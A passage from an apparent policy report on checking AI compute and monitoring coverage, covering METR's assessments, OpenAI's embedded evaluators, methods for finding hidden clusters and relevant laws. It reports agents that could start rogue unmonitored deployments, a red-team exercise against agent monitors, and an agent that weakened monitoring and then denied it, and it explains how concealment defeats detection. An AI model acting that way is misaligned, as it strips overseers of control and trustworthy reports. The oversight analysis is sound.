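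Before approving the release of their information, participants could also leave the pilot without outsiders knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with poor monitoring were more likely to leave, the published results would make the industry's monitoring look better than it is.

METR is open about most of these limits. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, while the risk report says METR didn't design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Both may well be right, since there was so little to compare the pilot with.

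Anthropic has also let METR attack its systems for monitoring internal agents. METR's *Featured Research* lists the March 2026 exercise, which a member of Anthropic's staff initiated, and METR used some of the findings in its risk report. Exercises like this test whether agents can get past a monitor that is already running, not how many agents are monitored. METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026, and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

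### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the main terms:

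| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and receives its monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
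| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's part alone amounts to about 500 working days, roughly 16 times as many as METR and Redwood had in the summer. But none of the four assessments is meant to check OpenAI's coverage claims. In Transluce's assessment, "coverage" means how much the alignment tests cover. METR will see monitoring records, but only for one training run. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a separate, broader assessment of the monitors but haven't settled its scope.

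Apollo may come closest to checking coverage. In the pilot, it will assess four claims about OpenAI. These don't include the claim that monitors are in place across all internal uses, which monika_j and Hobbhahn put first on their list for Apollo. But one of the four is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo can't properly confirm this without knowing how much internal use left searchable records, so it may have to examine coverage anyway.

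thezvi calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that the work is happening, but he doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That last omission matters most for coverage, because the statement that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools is exactly the kind of commitment such a check would test.

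Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could make other staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

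OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. It bases access on what each evaluation needs, and says it has tried to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. The security concern is reasonable, because evaluators who work with several developers could carry valuable secrets from one to another, and The Straits Times reports that companies are worried about this. But that risk is a much better reason to limit copying of source code than to leave out the question of whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, considers METR's part extremely narrow, but thinks the collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

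### Can a company redact an independent review?

METR and Redwood's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already led to a dispute about the word "independent". Critics objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report, and said other industries wouldn't call such a report independent. They added that a company unhappy with an evaluator's findings could end the arrangement, restrict future access or stop providing free use of its models. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

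METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies has affected its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

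However, the four companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. METR still published its conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly start rogue deployments, and it later estimated that a substantial share of OpenAI's agent traffic might not be eligible for monitoring. Neither result is flattering, so the companies evidently didn't control the conclusions. But readers see only what the companies let METR publish, so it is hard to judge how much their influence mattered.

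Apollo's terms deal with part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned from an employee and can't establish independently, but it can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which METR and Redwood couldn't guarantee in October.

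An evaluator's ability to choose which records it examines probably matters more for a coverage figure than its freedom to publish. A single percentage with a short account of the method, based on cloud bills, chip activity and the monitor's output, would be more useful than a long unredacted report based on the developer's own list of deployments. The published agreements give more detail about which models and monitoring records evaluators will see than about the records they would need to find work missing from that list.

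## Finding clusters and deployments that nobody has declared

Compute accounting can reveal undeclared work on declared clusters, but even a perfect account of every known cluster can't show whether an operator has another one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared clusters as a separate problem from undeclared work. An undeclared cluster may be inside a data centre that the checker already knows about, or it may stand alone at an unknown site.

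A developer might declare three clusters on a cloud provider's campus and rent a fourth in the next hall without declaring it. The provider's customer records or a visit to the hall would reveal the fourth cluster. Satellite images would only show the campus, which the checker already knows about. If the fourth cluster were in a converted warehouse instead, no provider would have a record of it, and new cooling equipment on the roof may be the first clue.

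A violator will choose the route with the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system of checks by its weakest one. If checks inside declared clusters would catch 99% of violations but the search for undeclared clusters would catch only 40%, the system's overall detection rate is close to 40%.

### Following the chips

A checker can start with the factories, because very few companies can make the parts and equipment for advanced AI chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. A checker with access to these companies' records could count every new chip, however small the site where it ends up.

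Chips become harder to follow once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to customers and others through server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace every chip through this network. They also expect paperwork checks to work only against sellers of low to moderate sophistication, because shipping documents can be forged. Ordinary delays cause false alarms, because a chip on a ship or in a warehouse has an invoice but isn't in a data centre yet.

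Sellers and cloud providers can also run "know your customer" checks, which banks have long used, on a buyer's identity, owners and stated purpose. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This could reveal a large user at one provider, but not one that divides its work among several. It would also flag some honest customers, since a start-up with few records and foreign investors can look like a front for somebody else. Checks by chip sellers take place before the sale, so they reveal nothing about a later resale.

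Location verification follows a chip after delivery. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds puts the chip within

$$d \le 100 \times t \text{ kilometres}$$

of the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it can't be more than 400 kilometres away, provided that nobody has extracted its key or taken over the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. Nvidia is developing a version that should appear first on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location verification on exported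 AI chips.

The checker has to investigate chips that don't respond, because someone may have switched them off or disconnected them. Most will have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would have 4,500 failures a year. Someone who had moved chips elsewhere could report them as broken, so the checker should ask to see some of the chips reported as broken.

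Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline is so short that an on-time arrival suggests the chip was already in the country. If 1% of a country's chips had gone elsewhere, 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Courier delays would cause some false alarms. The method needs a register of every chip and its owner, which doesn't yet exist.

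Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. But tracking works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if an agreement tracked every new chip, the search for hidden sites would matter only for chips made before the agreement began. About 20 million such chips already existed by 2026.

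### The size at which a site becomes visible

Researchers searching satellite images for AI data centres look mainly for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its public database. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three.

Cooling is the most useful feature, but the equipment that smaller sites need is less unusual. The table gives each site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. The power and cooling figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is based on each chip having a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second and reaching 40% of it, as in the earlier example cluster.

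| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling outside the building | Time to perform $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large water-cooled plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

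Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. Their main evidence is software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish that small sites are undetectable, because software that finds up to about half of them could plausibly miss four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

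Amazon's standard data centres can also be exceptions above the line, because they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, according to Epoch AI. It expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Finding a data centre on a map is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, then looks for the building. For example, when it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched pictures of the county for buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. If nobody has written about a site, researchers don't know which county to search.

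Searching a larger area produces more false alarms. About 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a search for cooling towers alone would produce about 3,000 candidates among 100,000 such buildings. A 10 MW data centre would stand out somewhat, because its towers are tall and sit on the ground next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW data centre has equipment that looks like that of many hotels and supermarkets.

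Thermal images help show whether a site is running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to take them. But the images don't show what the site is computing, and a state can bar foreign drones from its airspace.

Electricity records are useful because data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar patterns. The US government has identified 137 US cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to plausibly check one by one. For data centres above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation,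 and a site with its own generators may not appear in the company's records.

Deliberate concealment makes undeclared clusters harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a seabed site with 100,000 is technically feasible, under demanding conditions. Its construction would be much easier to notice than the finished site, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. According to the paper, a data centre would be much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. A search that concentrated on unusual locations would therefore miss the more likely ones.

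### Inspectors, employees and spies

An inspector inside a building can find a cluster of any size, including one in a hall that a customer did not mention. Inspections are the best check on undeclared clusters in known data centres, but someone must choose which buildings to visit. Inspectors can also be deceived, for example by the dummy servers described earlier. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against a list supplied in advance. Remote video inspections are less expensive but easier to fake, so they suggest asking staff to do something unscripted on camera.

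Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three can reveal sites of any size, and states could introduce them with little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, though, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $q$ of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is

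$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ = 1%, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, while one known to ten people has only a 10% chance. Small sites are therefore also harder to detect this way. The independence assumption overstates the chance of exposure, since an operator with something to hide would choose its staff for loyalty. Some reports will also be wrong, for example when an employee mistakes a confidential project for an illegal one.

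### How much of the world's compute outsiders can locate

Epoch AI's database is the best public measure of how much AI compute can be found from open sources. In November 2025 it covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates this update to September 16). The latest estimate, for December 3, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

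The share tripled in under a year, largely because researchers looked at more sites, so most of the remainder is probably unexamined rather than hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, covers mostly the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The 99 sites in its database average about 160 MW of computing equipment, 16 times the level at which satellite imagery becomes reliable. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

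Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal whose models run there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's separate estimates, *AI Chip Owners*, attribute rented chips to the cloud company. Someone checking whether OpenAI had declared all its clusters would therefore need the cloud providers' contracts, even if satellites had found every data centre.

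Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much compute can be missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations document nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute is missing from those sources. An earlier working paper by Grunewald and Fist, published by the think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

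Some evidence of undeclared clusters comes from comparing countries' trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use the $3.2 billion difference to identify a trade route to examine, but not all of it is smuggled AI chips. Many servers contain no AI chips, and customs offices can record different countries of origin for the same shipment.

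Purchase records can reveal quantities of chips far too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

These chips are missing from US records, but the clusters that contain them aren't necessarily secret. Many of the chips may be in well-known Chinese data centres, where satellite images would show the building but not where the chips came from.

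### From chips sold to chips unexplained

A checker can try to put an upper limit on hidden compute by subtraction. Let $S$ be all the compute that manufacturers have sold, $W$ the part still waiting for installation, $R$ the part lost or retired, and $L$ the share of installed compute that researchers have located. The unlocated remainder is then

$$U = (S - W - R) \times (1 - L)$$

Setting total sales to 100 makes the terms easy to compare:

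| Term | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold ($S$) | 100 | 95 to 105 | Assumed error of 5% |
| Awaiting installation ($W$) | 16 | 6 to 21 | Three months' delay (range one to four), if total sales double every year |
| Lost or retired ($R$) | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | The 0.45% yearly replacement rate, plus an allowance for scrapped older chips |
| Located share ($L$) | 46% | 30% to 79% | Epoch AI, December 2026 |

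The central estimate is (100 − 16 − 1) × 0.54, or about 45. Setting every term to its least or most favourable value gives a range of 14 to 69. Most of that uncertainty comes from the located share, since varying it alone gives 17 to 58. Better figures for broken chips would barely change the range. The real range may differ slightly, because Epoch AI also uses the sales total to calculate the located share, so an error in the total affects both terms.

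Even the lowest result is far too large to rule out a hidden cluster, because each point on this scale is at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two sites of 100,000 each.

Data on who owns the chips gives a tighter figure. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, which left 3.36 million with other owners. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these owners include smaller cloud companies, scientific laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

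A limit calculated this way is sensitive to accounting errors, and one such error was as large as the whole unexplained remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

The limit also applies only to hidden clusters made of chips without a known owner. A company that owns two million chips could keep 50,000 of them at an undeclared site, and Epoch AI would still count them as traced. This is the more relevant case for a developer or cloud provider with a large legitimate supply. Ruling it out requires a list from the company of which chips are in which building, and a check that they are there.

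### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem of accounts that are complete for declared sites but leave others out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the agency had been inspecting, in buildings its inspectors didn't visit. Other work had taken place at separate sites such as Tarmiya. Baker and colleagues say an undeclared cluster could likewise be inside a known site or outside it.

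Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's reliance on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a further, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report much more, including their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from the surroundings. The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. This lets it look for signs of undeclared activity as well as confirm that declared material is where it should be.

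Several of these ideas would suit AI. Chip factories could report their output as centrifuge factories do. A rule covering every building on a site would help find undeclared clusters in known data centres, particularly if it also covered every customer's equipment. Ansari argues that AI verification should also adopt the IAEA's standard for its equipment, which requires tampering to leave evidence but doesn't require it to be impossible.

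The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because AI training doesn't leave similar physical evidence. Inspectors can swab for particles of enriched uranium years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model is no different from one that has forecast the weather. Enriched uranium also has few lawful users, while universities, banks and film studios all have ordinary reasons to buy AI chips, so a large purchase of chips is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

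The greatest difference from nuclear material accounting is that model weights can be copied. An accurate material balance can in principle reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and every copy can be used to make more.

### Deployments on other people's computers

An undeclared deployment needs little hardware. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte. Two servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, together have 1.28 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run the model. They would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about a six-hundredth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Smaller models can run on a single chip or a laptop.

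Nobody has a list of all the copies of a model with openly released weights, because anyone can download the files, modify them and run them on hardware the developer doesn't know about. The developer can monitor its own service, but it can't calculate what share of all deployments is monitored because nobody knows the total. The same is true of stolen weights, although the developer's storage and network logs may show the theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a few heavily secured data centres and monitoring those closely. This could work for a model whose weights are still secret, but not for one whose weights have already been released or stolen.

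Internet scans can find some self-hosted model servers. A scanner tries every public IPv4 address on the network ports that popular model-serving programs use. At a million addresses a second, scanning all of the about 3.7 billion addresses takes roughly an hour per port. When a program responds, the scanner requests a list of its models. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, returns this list without requiring a password. Researchers then remove duplicates from the results, along with decoy servers that security firms set up to attract attackers.

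The resulting count may be too high because many home connections change address from time to time. If 20,000 servers each had a new address every week, a four-week study that counted each address as a separate server would report 80,000. A single scan avoids most of this error but misses servers that are off at the time. The model names may also be wrong, since an owner can rename a model. Some installed models may never have been used.

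Scans miss far more deployments than they count by mistake, so their counts are a poor guide to the total number. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, so a scan finds only the installations whose owners have opened them to the internet, often by accident. Scans can't reach servers behind a company firewall or on a private network. Servers that require a password may respond without revealing that they run a model, and the IPv6 address space is too large to search completely.

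A developer that suspects an outside service of running a stolen copy of its model can send the service unusual questions and compare the answers with the original's. Similar answers would justify an investigation, though they could also come from a model trained on the original's output.

### Would anyone find a hidden project?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, is optimistic about finding large undeclared sites. It expects sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors to reveal computing that operators failed to report. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and public satellite pictures already show the power lines of aluminium smelters with similar needs. The proposal considers it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power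 through buried lines. Inspectors could visit sites that electricity data pointed to.

An analysis published by Epoch AI in November 2026 gives this view some practical support. It estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at around 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre. This shows how much outsiders can learn about a site of this size in China, though Huawei wasn't necessarily trying to hide it.

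Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical about finding secret data centres, but the two works conflict less than they appear to, and Aaron Scher is an author of both. The optimistic passages concern very large sites and governments willing to share records and admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart mainly worry about a well-resourced state that is actively hiding its work. Satellites still work against such a state, but the verifier may get no electricity data and no access to the building.

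According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the optimistic proposal would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Neither satellites nor any other remote sensing can detect clusters nearly that small, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on chip records, inspections and informants to find the smallest clusters it covers.

Training across several sites could make a large project look small. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, and each would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Slower connections between sites make training less efficient, but better methods are reducing that loss.

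More sites also give the checker more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. With 100 sites of 1,000 chips and a 1% chance each, it would be 63%. Dividing a project makes it less likely to be discovered only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. The chance of detection by satellite may well fall that fast, because a 1 MW site looks like a hotel. The chance of detection through chip records or informants probably doesn't, since the project still needs the same number of chips and perhaps more staff. But finding one small site wouldn't necessarily reveal the chips' purpose or lead to the other 99.

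Better algorithms will gradually make undeclared sites easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in a little over three years, and a site at the visible end of the table will have shrunk to a size at which it resembles its neighbours. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They think it could oversee the most advanced models for long enough that others can prepare defences.

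## What laws require developers to list, log and have audited

No law in the EU or the US requires an AI developer to give a regulator a complete list of its clusters or of the models its staff are running. The US came closest in 2023, when the federal government ordered companies to report large clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Current laws mostly regulate individual models and what developers publish about their risks.

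The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

| Regime | Must developers report clusters? | Must they report internal deployments? | Must they keep logs of what models do? | May an outsider test completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
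| EU AI Act | No | Not as a list | Only for "high-risk" systems, from December 2027 | The Commission can demand records, but no routine test exists |
| California, since January 2026 | No | Only summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, but the regulator may be able to add this | Only summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | No, but the regulator may be able to add this | Only summaries of risk assessments | No | From 2028, if the developer's own safety framework promises full coverage |
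| White House Accord | No | No | No | An outside auditor assesses the controls, on terms the Accord leaves open |

### The EU's rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which would take the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example about three days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The developer must also document how much computation the training took, but doesn't have to document which clusters it used.

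These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model used purely for internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and development before release. A developer could therefore probably use an unreleased model internally for months without notifying the Commission. The case for not notifying is weaker if the developer already plans to release the model in the EU, because the two-week notification deadline can start before training ends.

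The Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also register many of these systems in an EU database, where one entry can cover thousands of running copies. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Six months can be too short for investigations like those of 2026. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and by then a company that kept logs for only the minimum period might have deleted the transcripts.

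The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model using outside experts and access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could plausibly ask for cloud bills or scheduler records if it needed them to assess compliance.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance, comes closest to requiring an inventory. It asks signatories to keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store a model's unreleased weights, or to provide equivalent protection. Signatories also describe to the Commission how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But the register stays inside the company, and the description is part of a report due when the model goes on the market.

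### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about a month of computing on the example cluster. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding access for outside testers. Staff use and tests like those at Irregular therefore wouldn't trigger the public report that the law requires for a new deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summary doesn't have to include the number of internal deployments. By contrast, California already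 requires a comprehensive inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that its own agencies use.

New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not their clusters. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that enforces the law, and lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. That office, in the Department of Financial Services, could plausibly ask for a list of clusters without a new law, though a developer might challenge the request in court. Illinois's disclosure rule has similar wording.

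Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The audits and the safety frameworks they examine start on January 1, 2028, a year after the disclosure statements (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

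How thoroughly an auditor checks that a developer's list of deployments is complete will depend largely on how the developer words its framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the developer promises to monitor all internal deployments, the auditor has good reason to ask how it knows its list is complete, but if the promise covers only "high-risk" work, the auditor could sign off without looking for anything unlisted.

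The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors can still read policies under those limits, though matching millions of scheduler entries against cloud bills would be much harder unless the developer lets the auditor run its own matching software on site.

Illinois and New York set small penalties for large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One million dollars would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search through its old agent records. By comparison, a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $300 million.

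### Gaps a developer may not have to report

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reported 99% coverage without knowing about 250 unlisted workloads might well have this defence. The defence would depend partly on how hard the developer had looked for unlisted workloads, which gives developers some incentive to search.

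Discovering an unmonitored deployment doesn't by itself require a developer to file a report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The term covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, as far as is publicly known.

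The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent that weakened monitoring in October and then denied it comes closer to this category than an agent that openly launches an unmonitored server.

Whistleblower protection is also narrow. Illinois's AI law protects employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who finds payments for an unlisted cluster would probably not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law may apply.

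### The reporting duty that the US revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The initial threshold was a peak of $10^{20}$ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. The example cluster reaches this exactly, since it has $10^5$ chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ each. Companies also had to report on their training of models above $10^{26}$ operations.

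In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, which would also have covered activities planned for the following six months. The system was still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (date from PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

The reports would have given the government a list of clusters to compare with electricity data and chip sales. But companies would have written the list themselves. The threshold also applied to each site separately, so a developer with 60,000 chips at each of two sites could have stayed below it. The order didn't require companies to list their internal deployments.

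All three state laws now use the order's $10^{26}$ threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry, so a later president could revive the duty without a new law if Congress keeps that act in force.

Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of new models before release. It encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The review wouldn't cover models that a company never plans to release. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind the reviews (*ARI's Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework (2026)*).

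Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, promising to monitor their models during training as well as deployment. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also commits them to an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

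The outside auditor will assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could pass that assessment if every known monitor worked, even if its list omitted a whole cluster. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Auditors at two companies could therefore examine quite different things, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

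### Exported chips and cloud customers

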